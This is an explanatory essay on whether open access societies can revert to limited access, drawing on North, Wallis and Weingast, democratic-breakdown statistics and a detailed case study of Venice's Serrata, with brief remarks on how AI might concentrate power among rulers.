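# Can an open access order revert to limited access? Historical cases and the prospect under AI

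## Open and limited access orders, and what counts as a reversion

An open access order is a society in which anyone who meets general conditions may form a company, a party or another organisation, and in which the state controls organised violence under law. In a limited access order, a ruling coalition keeps the peace by reserving valuable rights and organisations for its own members. The economists Douglass North and John Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast developed the distinction in the 2000s to explain why economic and political development so often go together. In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), they counted about 25 open access orders, with some 15 percent of the world's population. Open access is about two hundred years old, and they call the limited access order the "natural state" because it has been the usual form of large societies for at least five thousand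 years.

If limited access is the historical norm, an open access order might fall back into it. Such a reversion would be a lasting change, in both politics and the economy, from rules that treat everyone alike to rules that depend on who a person is, backed by control of coercion. Artificial intelligence raises the question in a new form because machines may take over work for which rulers have so far needed many people to cooperate.

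### How a ruling coalition keeps the peace

*A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2006) begins with two armed leaders who live near each other. Each protects a small group of clients and is the other's greatest threat. Neither can safely disarm first, because the other might then kill him. So they keep fighting, although both would be better off at peace.

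The two leaders avoid war by dividing the land, labour and resources between them and recognising each other's share. People produce more when no one is fighting, and each leader keeps the gain from his share because he alone controls it. This gain is a rent, meaning income above what an asset or activity would earn if others were free to compete. Each leader would lose his rent in a war and can see that the other would too, so each can believe the other's promise not to attack. Both stay armed to balance each other and intimidate their own clients, and they have to renegotiate whenever one grows stronger.

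North and colleagues concede that the stronger leader would destroy the weaker and keep everything if he could be sure that no new rival would emerge. They assume that another armed leader always will, which makes sharing safer. Much of their argument depends on that assumption.

In a real limited access order, the bargain includes priests, politicians and traders as well as soldiers. Together they form the dominant coalition, the group of powerful people and organisations whose agreement keeps the peace and who share its privileges. One of the most valuable privileges is the right to form an organisation whose contracts the state will enforce. A member who breaks with the coalition stands to lose that enforcement. Such bargains are still common. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2024), in *Democracy, Capitalism, and Equality*, describe Kenya after its disputed election of 2007, when the country seemed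 close to civil war. The rivals Mwai Kibaki and Raila Odinga settled by rewriting the constitution so that Kibaki took the presidency and Odinga got the newly created office of prime minister.

The arrangements that keep the peace in societies of this kind also reduce their growth. North and colleagues compared annual growth in 184 countries between 1950 and 2004. In years when their economies grew, countries with incomes below $20,000 a head grew faster than rich countries without oil wealth (5.35 percent against 3.88 percent). But their economies shrank in about a third of all years, against a sixth for the rich group, and the falls were about twice as steep. This is a correlation, and it groups countries by income, which only roughly matches social order. It suggests that poor countries lack protection against bad years more than they lack the capacity to grow.

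### The four conditions of open access

The economic historian Reckendrees (2014), in *Weimar Germany*, condenses the theory into four conditions, all of them necessary.

The state must hold a monopoly on the legitimate use of violence, with the army and police under political control and politicians bound by rules. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman removed General Douglas MacArthur after he sought more authority than Truman would allow. A party in office must also depend on the support of economic and social interests it does not control, so that it would lose power if it misused the army.

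In an open access order, people must be free to form organisations without asking for a favour. Britain opened the corporate form in 1844, when it let founders register a company instead of obtaining a special act of Parliament. Such a change can lead to far more corporations. North and colleagues put the number of business incorporations in the United States between 1776 and 1800 at around two hundred. In 1997 the country had 4.7 million corporations.

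In an open access order, the law must apply to every citizen and organisation, and officials must enforce it impartially. Unemployment benefit, for example, goes to people who have lost their jobs, regardless of whom they know. North and colleagues contrast this with ration cards in India, which corrupt officials sold to the highest bidder.

The fourth condition is the double balance, the claim that political and economic access must match, so that closing one tends to close the other. An open economy keeps producing new firms and interests that no government controls. These can organise against a government that threatens them, and the opposition loses its backers if the independent firms disappear. Open politics gives an opposition party reason to expose the favours an incumbent hands out, and without that opposition nobody stops the government from choosing which firms survive.

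The evidence for the double balance is suggestive, but it is better read as a tendency than as a law. North and colleagues list the thirty richest countries and territories in 2000. Excluding the oil states and the places too small to have a democracy score leaves 21, and 19 of those have the highest score. The two exceptions are France, which falls just short, and Singapore, which ranks seventh on the list by income but 109th for democracy. Singapore shows that a country can be rich for a long time while its politics stay restricted.

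### Impersonal rules and identity rules

The two orders differ most visibly in the rules their legislatures make. An impersonal rule treats everyone, or everyone in a broad category, the same, while the content or enforcement of an identity rule depends on who the person or organisation is. According to Wallis (2022), in *An Alternative Institutional Approach to Rules, Organizations, and Development*, only a handful of societies began to make and enforce impersonal rules on a broad scale, and they did so in the mid-nineteenth century.

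Lamoreaux and Wallis estimate that in the early nineteenth century 80 to 90 percent of the bills that American state legislatures passed were identity rules, such as a pension for one named person, a divorce for another, or a corporate charter for a group of investors. In Indiana, an early case, politicians built their canal programme the same way, adding local projects to the bill until enough members would vote for it, and the state borrowed heavily to pay for them. The bank marketing Indiana's bonds stopped paying in 1839, and the state then defaulted.

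The political anger that followed led to a new constitution in 1851. It banned special charters of incorporation, prohibited private or local bills in seventeen listed situations, and required general laws wherever possible. A group that wanted to form a corporation now had to use the same law as everyone else. In the decade before the change, the legislature had passed between 300 and 550 laws a session; afterwards it passed around 150. General laws rose from about 10 percent of the total to between half and two-thirds, so their number roughly doubled even as the total fell. Indiana had made general laws the default, but between a third and half of its laws were still not general. Open access orders have always had some identity rules, so the presence of such rules is not enough to show a reversion.

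Most other states had adopted similar provisions by 1900, but the federal Constitution contains no such requirement. In 1946 Congress wrote the new norms into laws on administrative procedure and on its own organisation. These are ordinary statutes, which a later Congress can amend.

Impersonal rules can coexist with high taxes, heavy regulation and unequal outcomes. A safety law that binds every railway is impersonal even if it is burdensome. Exempting one railway because its owner supports the governor would make even a light rule an identity rule.

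### The doorstep conditions

Members of the coalition in a limited access order hold privileges that keep them from fighting each other. Opening the order would mean giving up those privileges, so it cannot be done by copying a constitution. North and colleagues argue that the change has to begin among elites, once three "doorstep conditions" hold. First, the rule of law applies among elites, with courts that settle their disputes and protect their contracts. Second, organisations, including the state, outlive the people who run them. Third, political authorities have consolidated control of the military, so no faction needs its own armed allies.

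Powerful people can then deal with one another through institutions instead of personal ties, and they may find it profitable to turn their privileges into rights, first for all elites and later for others. But they don't have to, and a society can stay on the doorstep of open access for generations, with good courts and thriving commerce, and then restrict access again. That is a real loss, but it isn't the loss of an open access order, because most people in the society never had those rights.

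### The claim that no transition has reversed

*In the Shadow of Violence* (North, Wallis and colleagues, 2013) states that "so far in history none of the transitions" to open access had been reversed. How far this is an empirical finding depends on which transitions count as complete.

Germany is the obvious challenge to the claim that no open access order has failed. Reckendrees points out that the theorists date the end of the German transition to the 1950s, so they do not count the fall of the Weimar Republic, the parliamentary democracy of 1919 to 1933, as such a failure. He argues that Weimar was an open access order from 1924 to 1930, which would make it the first to fail. If the theorists excluded Weimar only because it collapsed, their claim would be true by definition.

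North and colleagues apply a looser standard to the United States, placing its transition between 1800 and 1850. In 1850 slavery was still legal across the South and women could not vote, and North and colleagues themselves described the inclusion of African Americans as still incomplete in 2009. Lamoreaux and Wallis, who use the test of general laws, place the decisive changes in the last third of the nineteenth century. If the United States counts as an open access order in 1850, it is hard to exclude Germany in 1928.

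The claim still has content, because North and colleagues list traits that an observer can check in a given year without knowing what happened next: competitive elections, open entry into business, impartial courts, and political control of the army. Britain and the United States have had most of these for well over a century, through depression and two world wars, which is evidence of durability. But that record covers few countries and a short stretch of history, and it does not explain what keeps a society open. North and colleagues specify what an open access order needs to exist, but Reckendrees objects that they do not specify what would be sufficient for one to last.

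Some of the people closest to the theory have since softened the claim. Steven Webb, a co-editor of the 2013 book, treats reversion as an open empirical question. In *Becoming an open democratic capitalist society* (2015), he mentions ancient Athens as a possible open access order that ended in conquest, and he counts Vichy France as a return to limited access after the German victory of 1940. Conquest can end open access, but these cases are little evidence of whether it can decay from within. Lamoreaux and Wallis call it "an open question" whether the forces that resist closure are strong enough, and add only that they have held so far. The economist Arnold Kling is more confident in *North, Weingast, and Wallis*, where he judges the American order robust because the country is not going to ban whole classes of people from competing in politics or business. That sets a rather high bar for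 a reversion, because a government can also close an economy by favouring named firms one at a time, without banning anyone.

### A test for reversion

Since so much turns on definitions, the same five questions should apply to every case.

1. Who lost which right? People must have held the right and been able to use it, whether to vote, to found a party or to enter a trade.
2. Did the rules begin to name beneficiaries or targets? The naming can lie in the text or in the enforcement. A law in general terms becomes an identity rule when officials apply it only to their opponents. So does a law that turns on ancestry or race, because no outsider can ever come to qualify.
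3. Did politics and the economy both close? If only one did, the double balance implies that the mismatch should not last, and the next thing to look for is which side gave way.
4. Who controlled force? Excluded people have to comply, and it matters whether the pressure came from the army, the police or private militias, and whether any court or electorate could restrain them.
5. How long did it last? No number of years settles this. A closure that the next election or court ruling undoes is a deviation, and one that survives both is something more. North and colleagues found that the historic transitions to open access typically took about fifty years, so a reversion may also be under way for some time before anyone can be sure of it.

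A society that meets all five parts of the test has reverted. Many societies will meet only some parts, which makes them cases of partial closure.

Ordinary lobbying fails the test at the second question. Wegner (2014) observes that groups seek rents in every political order, but limited access orders depend on creating them. In an open access order, a lobbyist usually has to ask for a general law, which prompts everyone it would hurt to oppose it. Small oil producers in nineteenth-century Pennsylvania, for example, united against the much larger Standard Oil, with fair success. Lobbying moves closer to limited access when the law's category is so narrow that only one firm fits it, or when the favour depends on loyalty to whoever is in power.

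Democratic backsliding, the weakening of elections and of limits on the executive, is a political change. It may be the beginning of a reversion, and the double balance gives reason to expect the economy to follow. But the reversion is not complete until firms also need political favour to enter a market or stay in it.

A change of government is less than either, even when the new government reverses its predecessor's policies and rewards its friends. While Republicans held the White House in the late nineteenth century, Senator Simon Cameron of Pennsylvania controlled the federal jobs in his state, including thousands in its post offices, and people got them because of who they were. The Democrats who lost those jobs could still run businesses, publish newspapers and contest the next election.

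## What keeps an open access order open

Politicians in an open access order have as much reason as other rulers to reward their friends and punish their opponents. North and colleagues attribute their restraint to several mechanisms that make favouritism damaging to the government itself. Constitutional bans do not explain it, since governments in many limited access orders ignore similar bans. Each mechanism works only under certain conditions, some of which depend on technology.

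### Organisations that can coordinate a protest

Someone who protests alone against an abuse takes on the effort and risk and changes nothing, so most people stay at home. Organisations solve part of this problem. A trade union, a church or a manufacturers' association already has members, money and a way to reach decisions, and it can use them for politics whatever its original purpose. An abuse that hurts many people will usually hurt the members of several organisations, whose staff notice it even if most citizens don't follow politics. North and colleagues think this ability to mount opposition is a major reason limited access orders suppress organisations.

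For the mechanism to work, people must be able to found organisations without the government's permission and reach one another before the police can stop them. Cheap communication makes that easier, but cheap surveillance helps a government find the organisers first. The members also need something to withhold, such as labour, money or votes, or the government can ignore their protests.

Having many organisations does little to protect an open access order if each makes its own deal with the government. In *Democratic Resilience in the United States* (2025), the political scientist Robert Kaufman reports that the United States scores 0.98 on an index of civil society, compared with 0.81 for South Korea and 0.44 for Hungary. Yet many American corporate leaders and major universities sought separate deals with President Donald Trump's administration in early 2025.

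### The consensus condition

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose interests differ. The model helps to explain why groups settle separately.

Suppose that two groups, A and B, hold 8 each, and that the ruler can take 3 from one of them. Challenging him costs each challenger 1, and the challenge succeeds only if both groups join. If he tries to take 3 from A, the groups end up with the following:

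| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A challenges** | A 7, B 7 | A 4, B 8 |
| **A gives in** | A 5, B 7 | A 5, B 8 |

Whatever A does, B keeps 8 by staying out and only 7 by joining, so B stays out. A expects this and gives in, because a lone challenge would leave it with 4 instead of 5. The ruler keeps the 3, and the groups have 13 between them instead of the 14 they would have had if they had both resisted.

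B may decide differently if it expects to face the same ruler again. Suppose that a successful challenge makes him leave both groups alone from then on. If the groups do not challenge the first taking, they never regain the lost rights, and the ruler takes 3 from one of them in every later period, with each equally likely to be the victim. B can then expect an average of 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 in each later period.

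How much this worries B depends on its discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. Receiving 1 in every later period is worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). B therefore joins if

7 + 8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 6.5δ/(1 − δ).

This simplifies to 1.5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.4. B will give up 1 today to avoid an average loss of 1.5 in every later period, unless it cares very little about the future.

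The ruler can make this harder by paying the spared group 1 each period out of what he takes. B then gets 9 today if it stays out. In later periods it gets 9 when he spares it and 5 when he doesn't, an average of 7. The condition becomes

7 + 8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + 7δ/(1 − δ),

which gives δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3, about 0.67. If a period is a four-year term of office, B would have to value a gain next year at no less than about 90 percent of the same gain now. A company with a loan to refinance, or an executive close to retirement, might not.

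The answer also depends heavily on whom the ruler is likely to pick next. If B puts its chance of being the victim in any later period at p, the threshold without a bribe is 1/(1 + 3p). The threshold is 0.4 when p is 0.5 and 0.77 when p is 0.1. When p is 0, the threshold is 1, so a group that feels completely safe never joins, however patient it is. A ruler who always takes from the same unpopular minority therefore has much less to fear than one who might turn on anybody.

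Even if B is patient, its challenge fails unless A joins too. Each group has to expect the other to act, so both must see the same event as a breach. This is the consensus condition, which requires citizens to agree on what counts as a breach by the government and to react to it together. A constitution can help by setting clear limits in advance, such as a deadline for the next election. But people also need to hear of the breach and to know that others have heard. If half the country hears that the president stole an election and the other half hears that he prevented a theft, they will not react together.

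The same reasoning applies inside the state. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that widely known laws can restrain a ruler because such laws lead soldiers and other officials to expect one another to refuse an abusive order.

### Limited stakes and an opposition that wants to win

Economic competition usually happens at the margin. A carmaker that falls behind loses some sales, but its rivals can rarely wipe it out in the short run. An election, by contrast, can give one side control of the whole government. If the winners could then seize the losers' property, the losers would have good reason to fight instead of conceding. According to North and colleagues, successful constitutions limit what any one election can decide by putting some rights out of the winner's reach and dividing power among several institutions.

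Wallis (2011), in *Institutions, organizations, impersonality, and interests*, compares two disputed elections. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of George W. Bush, and Al Gore and the Democratic Party accepted the decision, though they lost a great deal by it. After Kenya's 2007 election, hundreds of people died in violence before Kibaki and Odinga reached a deal. The Democrats in 2000 could expect to keep their property and compete again in four years, which makes defeat much easier to accept. The United States and Kenya differ in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates this mechanism more than it tests it.

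The stakes of an election stay limited only while the losers believe the winner cannot use office to become unbeatable. Anything that lets a few officials do more without the cooperation of others makes that harder to believe. The losers would have more to fear from a president who could monitor every opposition organiser from one office than from one who needed thousands of willing police officers to do it.

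An opposition party already has reason to expose an incumbent's favours, and it can also defend the people he mistreats, turning a complaint from one firm or town into a national issue. This works only if the party can reach voters and take office if it wins, and if enough of those voters care. A small, disliked group may have no party willing to defend it, and the other groups in Weingast's game also have the least reason to help it.

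### People who leave and taxes that fall

Skilled workers and owners of capital can move to countries where the rules are fairer, so a government that hands out many privileges may lose investment and talent. This requires open borders and somewhere better to go, and limited access orders often weaken it by restricting emigration and the export of capital. It protects programmers, who can leave in weeks, more than the owners of mines or power stations, who cannot take them abroad. Leaving can also help a bad government, since the people who go are no longer there to organise against it.

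The last mechanism is the government's dependence on tax revenue. Most open access orders finance themselves with broad taxes, typically on income or value added. If favouritism shrinks the economy, tax revenue falls, so the government has less to spend on its supporters while more voters are out of work. This restrains a government only if it needs that revenue, and it may not need it if it can fund itself from oil or, in future, from the output of machines instead of workers' wages.

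The damage must also be large and fast enough for politicians to feel it. *Democracy in Decline*, a working paper, estimates that after democracy breaks down, income per head is about 1.5 percent lower on average and 4 to 6 percent lower after two decades. That is a loss of only 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year, which a leader could easily blame on something else. The estimate is for the loss of democracy, and a government that also closed its markets might do more harm. Still, it suggests that falling revenue is a weak restraint on its own, especially over a single term.

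Limited access orders also have markets, taxes and often elections. North and colleagues argue that these restrain rulers less there because people cannot freely form the organisations that would make use of them. The mechanisms depend on one another, so a government that first weakens independent organisations will find voters, investors and courts easier to deal with.

### How often rich democracies have broken down

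The record of open access orders is too short to calculate how often they revert. The closest substitute is the record of democratic breakdown, which covers only the political half of the question.

The best-known finding comes from *Modernization* (1997), in which Przeworski and Limongi classified the governments of 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990 as democracies or dictatorships and counted how often each kind fell at different levels of income.

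| Income per head (1985 dollars) | Years of democracy | Breakdowns | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% |
| 3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| 4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% |
| 5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Above 7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, with an income of $6,055 per person in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that level and none collapsed, whereas 39 of the 69 poorer ones did. No democracy above $7,000 fell even in the 107 years that followed a year of stagnant or falling income.

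Przeworski and Limongi's explanation is a version of the argument about limited stakes. Each side can accept a share of the national income through elections or fight for all of it. Extra income matters less to people who are already well off, so there is less to gain from winning in a rich country. There is also more to lose, because the country would take longer to rebuild what the fighting destroyed. They acknowledge that this is hard to prove. Income might stand in for education, for instance, but its effect remained when they controlled for years of schooling.

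Later estimates for the United States are also very low. In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), the political scientist Daniel Treisman used income, growth, democratic experience and other factors to estimate the chance of democratic breakdown in a given year. For a country like the United States, he put it at about 1 in 2,500 using the Polity dataset and 1 in 1,400 using V-Dem. The chance of losing a "free" rating from Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on political rights and civil liberties, was higher, at about 1 in 170. On the Polity measure, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to break down than the United States in 2018. He found no democracy that had failed at an income above about $26,000 a head or after more than 52 years, excluding foreign occupations. The version published in 2023, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, again calls the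 probability of an American breakdown "extremely low".

These figures are a good reason not to treat every attack on a court or newspaper as the start of a collapse, but they are much weaker evidence that a collapse cannot happen. Even if the 736 years without a breakdown were independent draws, the true risk could still be as high as about 0.4 percent a year, or nearly one in five over half a century. The years were not independent, because they came from just 32 democracies over the same four decades, and many of those countries were allied with the United States in the Cold War.

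The income level above which democracies seemed safe has also risen. Adjusted for American inflation, Argentina's $6,055 is roughly $13,000 in 2011 prices. Treisman's list of the richest democracies to fail includes Malaysia in 2014 at $22,000 and Hungary in 2018 at $26,000. Some of the increase may come from the datasets' different definitions of breakdown, but both countries would have seemed safe by the 1997 figures. The United States, at $55,000 in 2018, was far richer than any democracy that had failed, so any estimate of its risk has to extrapolate beyond those cases.

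It is also unclear whether wealth itself protects an open access order. *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* finds that, after controlling for lasting historical differences between countries, higher income does not prevent democracies from becoming dictatorships. If some older feature of rich democracies made them both rich and democratic, a government could damage that feature while the country stayed rich.

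The usual way for a democracy to fail has changed as well. Coups have become rarer, and elected incumbents were responsible for 76 percent of the failures in Freedom House's data since 1972. A democracy's wealth and age may protect it less against this gradual kind of failure than against coups. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes 2024) finds that economic inequality is among the strongest predictors of democratic erosion. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an American Federation of Teachers article about this research, reports that a democracy's age gave it little protection and that income had a smaller and less consistent effect than inequality. Still, *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, finds that democracies that began to erode survived more often than they collapsed.

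Political scientists who judge the United States directly are far more worried than the base rates suggest. Bright Line Watch surveyed 568 of them in July 2026 (*A Partial Democratic Rebound?*, 2026). On average, they gave a 27 percent chance that the country would have unfair elections and weak checks on power in 2032, and a further 8 percent chance that voters would be unable to remove their leaders at all. Treisman's V-Dem estimate implies a risk of less than half a percent over six years. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about the present, since 41 percent of the experts thought American elections were already unfair and the checks weak. These experts have also tended to be too pessimistic in the past, and people who follow events closely can overreact to them. But a model fitted to earlier breakdowns can miss a new kind. The base rate is a sensible starting point, but it deserves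 less weight the more a country's conditions differ from those in which it was measured.

### Durable parties as a safeguard

Rich democracies could have survived this long even if the mechanisms are necessary but not sufficient to keep a society open, because other factors may also have contributed. Their survival therefore doesn't answer Reckendrees's objection that the theory never says what would be sufficient.

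Wallis (2022), one of the theorists, concedes in *Organizations not Atoms* that the 2009 book relied on competition to explain why open access orders work better. But limited access orders are also highly competitive, to the point where violence is a real threat, so competition alone cannot explain the difference.

The newer explanation is that consolidated party systems keep open access orders open. Lamoreaux and Wallis call a party system consolidated when a few major parties last a long time and have a reasonable chance of governing. These parties do not suppress their opponents when they win or disappear when they lose. New parties can still form, though few have a real chance of governing.

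Wallis contrasts these parties with the factions that came before them. In the legislatures of the early nineteenth century, many small, short-lived groups each sought their own privileges. A faction could not count on surviving a defeat, so it had little reason to protect rules that might help it later. This changed when elections were open and competitive, the winners gained control of the administration, and any law they made had to apply equally to the losers. A party could now survive a defeat, so each major party had an interest in defending impersonal rules even while in power, because it expected to need them in opposition.

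Lamoreaux and Wallis argue that elections can do harm where such rules are missing, because the uncertainty of an election makes leaders create more privileges to hold their allies together. They find that in 2000 income and democracy were clearly correlated across all countries without large oil wealth (a coefficient of 0.55), but hardly at all among the poorest 66 (0.08). That fits their view that elections alone do not bring prosperity. It does not test the claim about parties, because they acknowledge that their democracy index is a poor measure of whether a country's parties are consolidated.

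Weingast's game suggests why durable parties might help. In the game, the spared group joins the victim in resisting when it has a substantial chance of being the next victim and a strong interest in the future. Two evenly matched parties that expect to last for decades both meet these conditions. But a party has less reason to protect the losers if it no longer expects to lose, or if its leaders care only about the next election or about keeping a single politician's favour.

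The argument therefore explains why a healthy party system would defend impersonal rules, but it explains much less about what keeps the parties healthy. Parties depend on the same rules they are supposed to protect, and Wallis deliberately leaves aside why legislatures adopted those rules. Party systems show signs of strain. Kaufman considers the polarised two-party system the weakest part of American democracy. In *Professor Przeworski*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, Adam Przeworski denies that there is a worldwide crisis of democracy, but he calls the recent weakening of political parties and the instability of party systems unprecedented.

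## Venice after 1297: rich merchants close the council and the trade

Medieval Venice was never an open access order. Its parliament, the Great Council, represented a limited group of families, and some of its merchants dealt in slaves. At its most open, the city resembled the societies that North and colleagues place on the doorstep of open access. Its closure between 1297 and 1323, which historians call the Serrata, therefore cannot show that an open access order can revert. But the laws, membership lists and hundreds of business contracts survive, so historians can follow the closure in detail. The people who carried it out had grown rich in the relatively open economy they then restricted.

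### How trade opened the city

Venice elected its ruler, the Doge, but for two centuries almost all Doges came from a few families. In *International Trade and Institutional Change*, the economists Puga and Trefler (2014) found that every Doge between 810 and 1032 was related to another Doge. They argue that long-distance trade broke this pattern. After Byzantium regained the eastern Mediterranean sea lanes in the 960s, many more Venetians became rich enough to influence politics. Sixty-five people endorsed one of the Doge's official documents in 960. Another had 128 endorsers in 982, about half of them from families that no earlier Venetian document mentions.

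In 1032 a silk merchant, Domenico Flabanico, became Doge after leading a revolt against the ruling family. From then on, a Doge could not appoint his successor and had to accept the decisions of two judges. In 1172 a crowd killed the Doge after his fleet failed to free 10,000 Venetians seized by the Byzantine emperor. The leading merchants then set up the Great Council. Each new Doge had to swear an oath listing what he could not do, and the council lengthened the list at every election. The merchants also took power from the people below them, since the popular assembly lost much of its say in choosing the Doge.

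A contract called the *colleganza* opened trade to people with no capital. In its usual form, an investor who stayed in Venice put up all the money, and a travelling merchant took it abroad to trade. The investor received three quarters of any profit and the traveller one quarter. The investor bore any loss, up to the amount he had put in.

In August 1199, for example, Giovanni Agadi entrusted 300 pounds of Venetian pennies to Zaccaria Stagnario, who was sailing to Constantinople. If Stagnario had doubled the money, Agadi would have received 525 pounds and Stagnario would have kept 75. Stagnario was the grandson of a slave. By 1207 he was advising the Venetian governor in Constantinople and financing other men's voyages to a slave-trading port on the Black Sea.

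The council's membership lists show how far such careers reached into politics. Lists survive for 20 yearly sessions between 1261 and 1296, and Puga and Trefler sorted their 8,178 legible entries by family. In the first three sessions, 162 families held seats, and 21 of them held half. By the last three, 47 of the 162 had dropped out, and 50 new families held 13 percent of the seats. Even some of the greatest families fell in rank. The Falier, who had produced two Doges, went from sixth place to seventeenth. But the families from the 1260s still held 87 percent of the seats, so they closed the council more to protect their position than to regain it.

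### Closing the council

The first attempt to make seats hereditary failed. In 1286 the heads of the Council of Forty, a smaller governing body, proposed that only men whose paternal ancestors had sat on a council should normally be allowed to sit on one. The Great Council voted 82 to 48 to keep the existing rules, with ten members undecided. *The Serrata of the Greater Council of Venice, 1282–1323* (Kohl 2014) collects this bill and the laws that followed it.

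Under the law of February 1297, which did not mention ancestry, anyone who had sat in the council in the previous four years could return if 12 of the Forty approved him. An outsider needed the same 12 votes, but one of three nominators had to propose him first, and the nominators acted only when the Doge and his advisers told them to. Over the next 26 years, the council made it steadily harder for a new man to enter.

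| Year | What a new man needed |
|---|---|
| 1297 | Nomination, then 12 votes in the Forty |
| 1300 | Prior consent from a majority of the Forty |
| 1307 | Prior consent from five of the Doge's six advisers and 25 of the Forty |
| 1310 | Five advisers, 30 of the Forty and a majority of the Great Council |
| 1315 | Five advisers, 30 of the Forty and two-thirds of the Great Council |
| 1323 | Proof from official registers that his father or grandfather had been a member |

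Together, the laws in this series replaced a rule about recent service with an identity rule based on ancestry, although none of them named a family and some changed little more than a number. The criminal law also began to distinguish people by rank. After an armed rising in June 1310, the council exiled rebels who were, or could be, members of the Great Council and left the punishment of the others to the Doge.

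While the council made entry harder for later applicants, it also admitted many newly rich families. It grew from an average of 415 members before 1297 to about 950 in 1323. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 150 had held them just before the closure. Another 31 had lost their seats earlier and regained them, and 76 do not appear in any surviving list from 1261 to 1296. Most of the newcomers entered before 1310. Puga and Trefler think the old families gave them seats to keep them from leading a revolt. The seats may have worked like the bribe in Weingast's game.

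The larger council was also more willing to protect its members' places. In 1319 it abolished the nominators and let eligible men enter automatically at 25, or earlier if they drew a golden ball in a yearly lottery. The law passed by 506 votes to 83, and many of the men who voted for it had joined the council since 1297.

### Closing the trade and building up force

In 1324, a year after the last of these laws, the government forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their own assessed wealth. This directly restricted the colleganza, whose purpose was to let a poor man trade with a rich man's money. But the office that enforced the rule operated for less than a year at first, and later only from 1331 to 1338 and from 1361 to 1363.

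A change in the ownership of ships lasted longer. Private merchants had run most of the galleys, the fast armed ships that carried silk, spices and bullion. During the 1320s the state replaced these private galleys with its own, chose their routes and sailing dates, and auctioned the right to operate each one for a voyage. Only nobles, the members of council families, could bid. Commoners could still ship bulky goods on less profitable routes.

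Many Venetians resisted the closure of the council. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and 11 companions entered the council chamber, apparently intending to kill several members and force the rest to readmit the people they had excluded. Someone had overheard the plan, and the government hung the bodies of all 12 in St Mark's Square. The rising of 1310 failed after a defector revealed it and a storm kept two groups of rebels from coordinating their attack. Historians disagree about its cause. Guido Ruggiero thinks the rebels opposed the closure, while Gerhard Rösch emphasises personal motives and William Hazlitt a rivalry between clans.

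Within a month of the 1310 rising, the government created the Council of Ten to find the rebels' supporters. The Ten worked in secret and had their own police by 1319. In 1328 they executed two brothers for plotting against the nobility, and in 1355 they quickly defeated a Doge who tried to overthrow the Great Council. Puga and Trefler describe the Ten as unaccountable to the Great Council, although in standard accounts it elected them each year. As few as 20 families supplied the Ten's members in the fourteenth century, so the secret police were controlled by a much smaller group than the nobles who shared the Great Council's seats.

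### When the rich can close a city

Puga and Trefler explain the order of these events with a model in which wealth brings political power, and political power brings control of force. They divide the population into poor, middling and rich, with shares *P*<sub>L</sub>, *P*<sub>M</sub> and *P*<sub>H</sub>. The rich sit on the council. If they make their seats hereditary, the middling merchants lose their chance of joining it and may revolt. The poor already had little chance of a seat, so they stay out of the conflict.

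The rich control the state's forces, so each of them counts for β ordinary people in a fight, where β is greater than 1. They can close the council safely once

β*P*<sub>H</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>M</sub>.

If β is 3 and 60 percent of Venetians are poor, the rich need to be at least 10 percent of the population to close the council, because 3 × 10 matches the remaining 30 percent. An earlier attempt would provoke a successful revolt. But trade keeps making more merchants rich, so they eventually reach that share.

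Closing trade is harder because it also hurts the poor, who lose the chance to travel under a colleganza. The nobles, whose share is *P*<sub>N</sub>, now have to hold off everyone else:

β*P*<sub>N</sub> ≥ 1 − *P*<sub>N</sub>, or *P*<sub>N</sub> ≥ 1/(1 + β).

With β at 3, they need 25 percent of the population. A nobility of 10 percent would lose, so it has to admit newly rich families until it is large enough. If β were 9, 4 percent could close the council and 10 percent could close trade. Anything that gave a few rich people more force, as AI might, would reduce the number of allies they need to reward.

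The model reproduces the sequence in Venice, where the political closure began first, new families came in, and the restrictions on trade followed. This supports the model only modestly, because Puga and Trefler designed it with Venice in mind. It also treats β as fixed, whereas the nobles were building up their forces after 1310. In the model, no one joins a revolt that is bound to fail. The rebels of 1300 and 1310 evidently thought they could win, and informers did much to defeat them, so the nobles may have closed the council before they were strong enough to do it safely.

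### Contracts and marriages

To find out whether the closure worked, Puga and Trefler read 2,833 commercial documents and identified 381 colleganza contracts from 1073 to 1342. They counted a merchant as a commoner if no one with his family name sat on the Great Council between 1261 and 1323.

| Period | Contracts | Contracts involving a commoner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1073–1200 | 65 | 27 | 42% |
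| 1201–1220 | 63 | 24 | 38% |
| 1221–1240 | 79 | 42 | 53% |
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 30 | 51% |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 22 | 27% |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 1 | 3% |

The fall is striking, but the evidence has two problems. No contracts survive from 1262 to 1309, so the commoners' share may have started to fall well before 1297. All 34 of the latest contracts also come from one notary, Felice de Merlis. Commoners took part in 7 of the 44 contracts he recorded between 1317 and 1323, or 16 percent, so the fairest comparison is between that share and the 3 percent in his later contracts. If nothing had changed, a fall at least that large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The contracts fit the laws of the 1320s but would not prove much on their own.

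The nobles who remained in the trade also came from more powerful families. In the contracts of 1241 to 1261, the typical merchant came from a family with less than one council seat a year, on average. In those of 1325 to 1338, the typical merchant's family had held about five seats a year before the closure.

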